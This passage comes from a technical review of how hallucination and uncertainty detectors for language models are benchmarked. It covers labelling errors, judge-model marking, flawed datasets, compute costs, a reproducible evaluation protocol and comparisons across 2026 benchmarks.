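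Responses of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off, whether or not they were correct. Repeating sentences in Mistral's responses, without adding any information, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

The choice of labels made less difference when answers looked more like the references. For Llama-3.1-8B, eRank's average AUROC was 0.127 higher with ROUGE labels than with judge labels, but only 0.029 higher when the prompt included five example answers.

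### Random and systematic marking errors

Marking errors do less harm if they are unrelated to the detector's score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens in that case. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ the share of answers marked right that really are right. Their result simplifies to

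$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a + b - 1)$$

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the labelling software flips 10% of the labels at random. If half of the answers are wrong, 90% of the answers labelled wrong are wrong ($a = 0.9$), 90% of those labelled correct are correct ($b = 0.9$), and the measured AUROC is 0.74. If one answer in ten is wrong, $a$ falls to 0.5 and the measured AUROC is 0.65. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough answers their ranking stays the same.

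The ranking of detection methods can change when the same feature of an answer affects both the correctness label and the detector's score. For example, whole-answer probability makes long answers look uncertain, and ROUGE-L marks many of them wrong. The detector then gets credit for flagging long answers that are actually correct.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of marking the answers. Scores based only on answer length were competitive when the marking relied on shared words or general text similarity, but came last when judge models marked the answers.

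In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length was still a useful signal when a judge model graded the answers. For Mistral with example answers in the prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the spread of lengths among ten answers reached 0.751, against 0.773 for semantic entropy.

Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. Santilli and colleagues told their models to answer in a single brief but complete sentence, which limits how much length can vary. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word trivia answer. Marking software can't explain every length effect, though. Agnimo and colleagues found that token count was the strongest signal for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, where human annotators supplied the labels.

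### Judge models as markers

Judge models match human ratings better than word overlap does. Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. The scores closest to the human ratings came from a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. A smaller Qwen model generated the answers, so the judge may make some of the same mistakes, but these are less likely to matter because the judge also had the reference answers.

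In *The Illusion of Progress*, three annotators checked 200 answers. They agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. The researchers deliberately included many answers where the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't show how often either method is right on ordinary answers.

Results also vary between judges. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's measured performance could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging the results from four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges helped little further.

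They then tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the most favourable marking method. They compared 14 scores and counted how often each finished in the top three. Perplexity did so 12.5% of the time under the average of several judges and 44.4% under the most favourable marking. For the probability of the least likely token, the rate rose from 12.5% to 50%, and for P(True) it rose from 25% to 37.5%.

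Some tasks need no judge because code can check the output. Unit tests can check a program, and a simple script can check whether a text meets constraints such as a required number of words. On a dataset of such constrained texts, most judges produced a different ranking of detectors than exact checking did. The judges compared each text with a reference, but a text can meet all the constraints and have nothing else in common with the reference.

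P(True) and ChainPoll are especially hard to compare fairly because both use a model to judge answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model also marks the answers used to test the detector, its mistakes may count as correct detections. GPT-4's role in labelling RealHall raises a milder version of this concern, since ChainPoll used another OpenAI model. Matta and colleagues used the same Qwen model to write and evaluate answers in their main tests, but also tested nine other models on smaller samples.

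### Datasets that give the answer away

A fair comparison needs correct labels, and the wrong answers must not be easy to recognise for reasons other than being wrong. Friel and Sanyal reviewed 15 datasets for RealHall and rejected 11, mostly because the tasks were too easy for current models or unlike real use.

HaluEval's question-answering set contains hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request. They averaged 66 characters, while the clean answers averaged 14. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about 10% of the clean answers. This is consistent with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's later finding that a score based only on wording could perform almost perfectly on HaluEval.

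Perplexity looked like a good hallucination detector on SummEval because weak models wrote many of the summaries, and a modern model gives their garbled text a low probability. GPTScore, which measures perplexity after adding an instruction to the prompt, did about as well as plain perplexity on SummEval but had the lowest average AUROC on RealHall.

Newer models also made fewer mistakes on the same documents. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of SummEval's summaries, but in only 3% of those that ChatGPT wrote. At that rate, 1,000 summaries would include only about 30 with hallucinations on which to compare detectors.

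Friel and Sanyal found other problems too:

- In NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, GPT-4 marked 12% of the reference answers as hallucinated, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's. Many questions had no answer in the summary that the models received.
- Among the accurate passages in the SelfCheckGPT dataset, some were Wikipedia pages that the model had memorised word for word. Memorised text has an unusually high probability, which makes token probabilities look better at detecting errors than they are.

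The 2023 audit judged datasets by how difficult they were for gpt-3.5-turbo, so RealHall needs the same check with current models before anyone uses it on them. RealHall's word-overlap labels for DROP also favour long responses, which have more chances to share a word with the reference.

### One name, several methods

Published results for "P(True)" can come from quite different methods. Farquhar and colleagues showed the model its sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, while Matta and colleagues asked about one answer at a time. Both found that a sampling method outperformed P(True), but they tested different versions of P(True). Such prompt details can matter as much as the choice of method. On TruthfulQA, showing PaLM-2 the other candidate answers lowered its AUROC by 0.05, and rewording the judging prompt raised a small Qwen model's AUROC by 0.07.

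ChainPoll is even more sensitive to its prompt. On DROP, replacing the detailed prompt with an ordinary one moved ChainPoll from first place to behind both versions of SelfCheckGPT. The detailed prompt is unpublished, so a poor result for ChainPoll elsewhere may only be due to a worse prompt.

Token-probability baselines are at a disadvantage when researchers take the probabilities from a model that did not write the answer, as Friel and Sanyal had to. With open models, researchers can avoid this even for answers that already exist. Agnimo and colleagues ran each annotated RAGTruth response and its original prompt through the model that had written the response, and recorded the probability of every token. They could then use the human labels without generating new responses.

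For others to reproduce a baseline, a paper needs to state:

- the full text of every prompt, and where any solved examples came from
- whether the judge sees other sampled answers, how many, and whether duplicates remain
- which spellings of "True" and "False" count, and whether the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one
- the exact version of the judge model, its temperature, the number of votes, and whether it reasons before its verdict
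- how the software treats replies without a clear verdict
- the temperature at which the model wrote the answer under test
- how the answers were marked, including any cut-off and the treatment of refusals

A fair comparison needs a clear rule for scoring refusals, because papers handle them differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while Matta and colleagues leave them out. Agnimo and colleagues leave them out of one test and count them as correct in another, where the questions are about things that don't exist.

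### Measures that reward constant scores

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Matta and colleagues argue that confidence scores should obey the rules of probability as well as being calibrated. In their test with two-step questions, confidence should have been at least as high on the easier second step. Sample agreement broke this rule in 31% of cases, while scores close to certainty broke it in only 4.9%.

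Sample agreement had a far higher AUROC than asking the model for its confidence, although asking looks better on this consistency test. Matta and colleagues treat the apparent consistency as a side effect of nearly all the scores being close to 1, since one question can then rarely score much higher than another. A consistency test is therefore informative only alongside a measure of discrimination.

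The AUROC comparison is also uneven, because sample agreement used 16 answers per question, while P(True) needed only one short judgement of each answer. P(True) with the other samples in the prompt, or ChainPoll with a similar number of votes, would have been a closer match to sample agreement.

### Cost and access

Friel and Sanyal measure a method's compute by the number of extra responses it needs. ChainPoll needs five, SelfCheckGPT and G-Eval need 20, and GPTScore needs at most one. The table below adds the number of generated tokens and the access each method needs. $A$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $R$ is the length of one written judgement.

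| Method | Extra calls per answer | Extra generated tokens | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 0 or 1 | a few | text |
| P(True), one answer | 1 | 0 or 1 | token probabilities |
| P(True), ten samples shown | 11 | about 10$A$ | token probabilities |
| P(True), ten sampled verdicts | 10 | a few per call | text |
| P(IK) | 1 | 0 | model weights and graded answers |
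| ChainPoll, five votes | 5 | 5$R$ | text |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10, plus up to 45 pairs to compare | 10$A$ | text; token probabilities optional |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples, n-gram | 20 | 20$A$ | text |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples, prompt | 20, plus 20 per sentence | 20$A$, plus short verdicts | text |

Matching the methods by number of responses favours ChainPoll when answers are short, because its judgements are long. The judge's reasoning in the influenza example is 187 words, or roughly 250 tokens, so five such judgements use about 1,250 tokens.

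| Generated tokens | 10-token answer | 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll, five judgements | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 new answers | 200 | 6,000 |
| New answers that 1,250 tokens would buy | 125 | 4 |

ChainPoll generates about six times as many tokens as SelfCheckGPT for a short trivia answer, but about a fifth as many for a long response. Giving both methods 1,250 tokens on TriviaQA would allow SelfCheckGPT 125 samples. That might still not be enough to match ChainPoll, because in Manakul and colleagues' tests of SelfCheckGPT's prompt version, 20 samples were only slightly better than four.

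Reasoning models need more computation per call, because each new answer may follow hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. Long documents in the prompt also add computation, since every call has to process them again. Both ChainPoll and the sampling methods can run their calls in parallel, which reduces the wait but not the total computation.

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider, the model and the date. OpenAI's API did not return them for gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, but by September 2026 Kapikiran and colleagues could report P(True) for GPT-4.1. Developers should check the documentation for the exact model, and researchers should record when they ran their tests.

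A few probabilities per position are enough for P(True) if both "True" and "False" are among them. They are not enough for exact entropy, and the way researchers fill the gap matters. One earlier approximation rescales the top probabilities to sum to one and takes their entropy. If the top five tokens have a probability of 0.20 each, the result is 1.61 nats. It is also 1.61 if they have 0.02 each, although 90% of the probability then lies elsewhere. Friel and Sanyal's version, pseudo-entropy, keeps the original probabilities inside the logarithm:

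$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \tilde{p}_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability, $\tilde{p}_i$ is the rescaled one, and $M$ is the number of tokens returned. The result is 1.61 in the first case and 3.91 in the second.

### A protocol for running the baselines

1. Choose questions like those the system will face. Set aside some of them for choosing prompts and cut-offs, and use the rest only for the final test.
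2. Generate one answer per question, save its token probabilities if the interface returns them, and have every method score that same answer.
3. Mark the answers with at least four combinations of judge model and prompt. None of these judges should also serve as a detector. Have people check a random sample, and report the share of wrong answers and the rule for refusals.
4. Include answer length and perplexity as baselines. Report AUROC among answers of similar length as well as overall.
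5. Run P(True) on one answer without solved examples, then with ten samples shown, and give the results separate names.
6. Run ChainPoll with the same judge model as P(True), using one vote and five votes, with and without written reasoning. This separates the effect of voting from the effect of reasoning.
7. Calculate semantic entropy from the same ten samples that P(True) sees.
8. Report calls and tokens for every method, and compare methods at a similar cost.
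9. Give a margin of error for each difference. Agnimo and colleagues draw 1,000 random resamples of the answers and calculate both detectors' AUROCs on each one. Small tests can settle little: with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of about 0.07 either way.
10. Repeat the test on at least one other model and one other dataset before claiming that a method is better in general.

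## Which methods do best when tested side by side?

Three large comparisons from 2026 ran many detectors on the same answers, and none found a method that was best everywhere. Two of them included P(True), which was close to guessing in one but was the best training-free method on several kinds of task in the other. None of the three included ChainPoll, so most of the evidence for it still comes from Friel and Sanyal's own tests.

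### What the benchmarks tested

Agnimo and colleagues ran their 46 estimators on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. They chose these older models because RAGTruth, their only dataset with human labels, contains responses from a fixed set of models. The other three tasks come from HalluLens, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge:

- PreciseWikiQA has short-answer questions generated from Wikipedia pages, which the model answers without seeing the page.
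- LongWiki asks for long factual responses.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, and the model should say that it doesn't know of them.

Each task has about 2,000 responses per model. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models. The averages for the two sampling versions of P(True) were calculated from the results for each model.

| | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal | RAGTruth |
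|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Whole-answer probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| P(True), ten sampled verdicts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| P(True), ten sampled answers shown | 0.51 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

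*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its main tests used the newer models Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model answered the questions itself, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers against references. The results exclude abstentions.

Their version of P(True), called self-evaluation, prompts the model to act as a strict teacher and end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The score comes from the probability of that verdict, where available. Because the model may write something before the verdict, the method can resemble a single ChainPoll vote.

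The next table averages their AUROCs over the four models. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on a model's internal states, using labelled answers from the same dataset as the test. The other methods in the table need no training.

| | Self-evaluation | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, eight datasets | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
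| RAGTruth | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Science theorems | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The weaker results in this second table may look better than they are. Of the roughly 540 AUROCs that Li and colleagues report for individual models, more than 30 lie between 0.50 and 0.52, but none is below 0.50. An uninformative score's AUROC should fall below 0.50 about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the reported figures use whichever direction of each score worked better, so an AUROC of 0.40 would have become 0.60. In live use, an operator without labels wouldn't know which direction to choose. Agnimo and colleagues kept the direction fixed, and many of their AUROCs are below 0.50.

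### Short factual answers

On PreciseWikiQA, semantic entropy clearly beat P(True) for every model:

| AUROC on PreciseWikiQA | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

This agrees with the ranking Farquhar and colleagues found in 2024, but P(True) did much worse here than in their tests, which included the same two Llama models. Their prompt also contained sampled answers and solved examples. Adding ten sampled answers here raised the average only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the solved examples may explain much of the gap.

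The questions were also so hard that 86% to 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. A model with so little knowledge of a subject may be unable to judge its own answers.

Whole-answer probability did slightly better than semantic entropy for all three models, although it needs only one answer instead of ten. For Mistral, its prediction–rejection ratio was 0.50, meaning that rejecting answers by this score achieved half of an oracle's improvement over random rejection. The ratio was 0.45 for semantic entropy and −0.06 for P(True). Whole-answer probability penalizes long answers, which may have helped here because longer answers were wrong more often.

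In OpenHalDet's question-answering tests, the order of the two methods is reversed, with an average AUROC of 0.73 for self-evaluation and 0.62 for semantic entropy. The newer models may be better at judging answers, but the tests also differ in ways that put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and two of their eight datasets are multiple-choice, where an answer may be just a letter. For SelfCheckGPT, they replaced the letter with the text of the option before comparing answers, but they describe no such step for semantic entropy. Without it, a language inference model has little information for judging whether "B" and "C" mean the same thing.

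Self-evaluation's advantage over perplexity also depends on the model family:

| AUROC on question answering | Self-evaluation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Perplexity did better than self-evaluation on both Llama models but worse on both Qwen models, so a method chosen by testing one family could be the wrong choice for the other. Bouchard and Chauhan's 2025 experiments had already shown that the best single score varies by dataset.

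### Questions about things that don't exist

On NonExistentRefusal, a model makes an error when it accepts the false premise instead of saying that it knows of no such thing. The models did this in 83% to 96% of cases. For Llama-2-13B, the number of tokens in the response detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.87, probably because a refusal is shorter than an invented description. Claim-Conditioned Probability, which checks whether a model's alternative tokens would change a claim, reached 0.85.

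P(True) had an AUROC of 0.26 for Mistral, so it tended to score good responses lower than bad ones. The wording of the question may explain this. If the proposed answer is "I'm not aware of any such animal", it is unclear what "True" would mean, and the model may be more likely to answer "True" for a confident description. A developer could test this by asking the model whether the response is appropriate instead of true.

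For Llama-2-13B, P(True) scored 0.61 when Agnimo and colleagues read the token probability and 0.33 when they sampled ten verdicts. As on RAGTruth, the scores may differ because the two versions check different parts of the reply for "True". With Mistral, the sampled version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on every task, and the scores barely changed when the researchers resampled the data. This suggests that Mistral gave nearly every answer the same verdict, in which case sampling more verdicts would not help.

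### Long answers

LongWiki measures how much supported information a response contains as well as how much of it is unsupported. A language model splits the response into $m$ claims, and the judge decides how many of them, $s$, Wikipedia supports. Precision is $s/m$. Recall compares $s$ with a quota of 32 claims and cannot exceed one. When $s$ is 32 or less, the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

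$$F = \frac{2s}{m + 32}$$

For the AUROC, a response counts as an error if $F$ is below 0.5. A response with 36 claims therefore needs at least 17 supported claims to avoid counting as an error. A response with only ten claims, all of them supported, scores 0.48 and counts as an error even though it contains no hallucination. Rating a short, accurate response as reliable can therefore lower a detector's AUROC.

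Most scores were close to chance on this task. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.49, depending on the model, and semantic entropy had 0.51 to 0.58. The number of tokens was uninformative because responses clustered at the length limit. For Llama-2-13B, more than 99% reached the 256-token limit.

The best results came from methods that look for contradictions between whole responses. One of these, DegMat, has a version that uses the probability $C_{ij}$ that response $i$ contradicts response $j$, as estimated by a language inference model. With $S$ sampled responses, the score reduces to the average of these probabilities:

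$$U = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} C_{ij}$$

Its AUROC was 0.61 for Mistral, 0.65 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 for Llama-2-13B. Semantic entropy puts accurate responses that mention different facts in separate groups, even though they don't contradict each other.

All of these methods score the response as a whole, without first splitting it into claims as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies. The weak results therefore apply to scoring long text as a whole.

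### Answers based on a supplied text

On RAGTruth, the best score was different for each of the three older models:

| AUROC on RAGTruth, human labels | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| AttentionScore | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Number of tokens | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

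AttentionScore uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It was the steadiest of these scores, but it may partly measure length, because its values correlate with the number of tokens. AlignScore, a separate model that checks the response against a reference text, averaged 0.71 and varied little between the three models.

With Mistral, semantic entropy did worse than guessing because the samples tended to vary more in meaning when the original response was fully supported. This can happen when a text can be summarized in several ways. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data. If one of these tasks has more hallucinations but less varied responses, that alone could make the score worse than guessing.

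Average AUROCs on RAGTruth are higher in OpenHalDet than in the study by Agnimo and colleagues, at 0.69 compared with 0.44 for perplexity and 0.58 compared with 0.42 for semantic entropy. OpenHalDet used responses from newer models, labelled by GPT-4o mini instead of human annotators. The choice of score direction could also explain some of the difference. If Agnimo and colleagues had reversed each AUROC below 0.50, their averages would have been 0.60 for perplexity and 0.58 for semantic entropy.

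Self-evaluation's AUROC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.54 for Qwen3-14B to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model was better than the Llama model at judging its own short answers, so a model that does better on short answers won't necessarily do better on RAGTruth. On one-sentence news summaries, no method in the table, including the trained classifier, averaged more than 0.63.

These results don't show how well ChainPoll would do. A judge that reasons in writing can go through the supplied text claim by claim, but neither benchmark includes an instruction to do this. Without that instruction, sampled verdicts were informative on RAGTruth only for Llama-2-13B.

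### Reasoning, code and tool use

Self-evaluation did best in maths, with an average AUROC of 0.79, about the same as the trained classifier's 0.78. It scored at least 0.75 for each of the four models. Self-evaluation may do better in maths than on factual questions because a model has more information to use when checking a worked solution than when recalling the same fact again.

Semantic entropy averaged only 0.56 in maths, but this may reflect how Li and colleagues applied it. Two long solutions rarely entail each other sentence by sentence, even if they reach the same result, so each sample may end up in its own group. Grouping the samples by final answer alone would avoid this. The software also weights the samples by their probabilities. If these are totals over all the tokens, as the paper's description suggests, small differences per token add up. For example, if two solutions have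 log probabilities of −60 and −65, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. The entropy is then 0.04 nats, which indicates near certainty even if the solutions disagree.

Self-evaluation also had the highest average of all the detectors on code, at 0.68, but this result is much less certain. One of the two code datasets, HumanEval, has 164 problems, and Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 33. If half of them were solved correctly, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. The labels are also questionable, because GPT-4o mini marked the programs by comparing them with reference solutions, and a correct program can look very different from the reference.

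When the models had to choose a software tool and write the command to call it, perplexity averaged 0.77 and self-evaluation 0.68. Trained classifiers did much better, with SAPLMA at 0.89. Self-evaluation was weakest on multilingual multiple-choice questions, averaging 0.55 compared with 0.70 for perplexity.

The trained classifiers had an advantage throughout because they could train on 60% of each dataset. They may not do as well for an operator whose users ask new kinds of questions. Even with this advantage, ICR Probe, another classifier trained on internal signals, averaged only 0.60 on question answering.

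### When only the text is available

Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on four models and four dataset settings, with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Their survey of methods covers semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and BSDetector, but not ChainPoll or P(True), although ChainPoll and a version of P(True) with sampled verdicts would have qualified.

No method did best in every setting, but hybrid methods, which combine different kinds of evidence, did well in most. On open questions, having the model compare several candidate answers and averaging its stated confidence over repeated samples also generally did well. When the possible answers were known in advance, methods that used the whole list had a clearer advantage.

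Averaging stated confidence is the closest of these approaches to ChainPoll. In one version, the model reasons in writing, answers and then states its confidence, and the software can repeat this several times. The result is mildly encouraging for ChainPoll, since it suggests that repeated judgements can contain more information than one. But unlike ChainPoll, which judges the same answer every time, this method may produce a new answer on each run, so its average also reflects how much the answers vary.

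OpenHalDet suggests that a single stated confidence is a weak signal. For Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence averaged 0.58 over all scenarios, while the three methods that compare sampled answers reached 0.68 to 0.69. Asking for a number between 0 and 1 also did worse on average than asking for a verdict in five of the table's six rows, all but RAGTruth.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

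When Agnimo and colleagues resampled the responses, the standard deviations of the AUROCs were mostly about 0.01 on RAGTruth, 0.02 on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki, and up to 0.04 on NonExistentRefusal. If two AUROCs each have a standard deviation of 0.02 and their errors are independent, a difference of more than about 0.055 is unlikely to be due to chance. The errors are often correlated when both methods score the same answers, which would lower this threshold.

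By this standard, semantic entropy's lead over P(True) on PreciseWikiQA is real for all three models, since the smallest gap is 0.12. Whole-answer probability leads semantic entropy there by only 0.02 to 0.05, which is too little to establish a lead for any one model. On RAGTruth, whole-answer probability is ahead by 0.07 to 0.44, well beyond sampling error.

These margins apply to other answers from the same models to similar questions. They don't cover a change of task, which made a much larger difference. Agnimo and colleagues compared the estimators' rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

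| What changed | Kendall's $\tau$ | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The task, with the same model | 0.09 to 0.13 | 55% to 57% |
| The model, on LongWiki | 0.71 | 86% |
| The model, on PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 | 83% |
| The model, on RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| The model, on NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 | 65% |

A ranking from one task is almost useless for choosing a method for another. A ranking for short factual questions carries over better from one model to another, at least among these three models. Across all tasks and models, semantic entropy ranked 24th on average, and P(True) with sampled verdicts ranked 31st. Claim-Conditioned Probability was among the most consistent of the methods that performed well.

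The choice of judge and evaluation metric mattered less. When Qwen2.5-72B replaced Llama as the judge, the estimator rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.91 to almost 1. Ranking by the prediction–rejection ratio instead of AUROC gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.98.

Li and colleagues give no margins of error with their main results and used a single random seed, so differences of a few points between their averages should count as ties, especially for code. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy also have identical AUROCs, to four digits, in five places. Li and colleagues say the entropy method falls back on a single answer's token probabilities when the samples' probabilities are missing. This would produce the same ranking as perplexity, so the matching entropy scores may not test repeated sampling.

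### Comparisons still missing

The most obvious gap is that none of the benchmarks compares ChainPoll with P(True) using the same judge and the same answers. Agnimo and colleagues come closest by sampling ten verdicts, but they didn't ask for reasoning. The benchmarks also don't compare ChainPoll with semantic entropy or the better versions of SelfCheckGPT.

Researchers have compared P(True) with semantic entropy many times, but mostly on small open models. The largest model in OpenHalDet's main results has 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the study by Agnimo and colleagues has 13 billion. Neither study includes a current frontier model. Farquhar and colleagues expected P(True) to become more competitive as models improved. Its better results with the newer models in OpenHalDet fit that expectation but don't confirm it, because the prompts, questions and labels also changed.

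Testing on a frontier model would also take many questions, because it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. Telling an AUROC of 0.70 from one of 0.75 takes roughly 270 wrong answers, even with plenty of right ones, if the errors in the two estimates are independent. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 5,400 questions. Harder questions would reduce the number, but the result would then apply to hard questions rather than the ones users usually ask.
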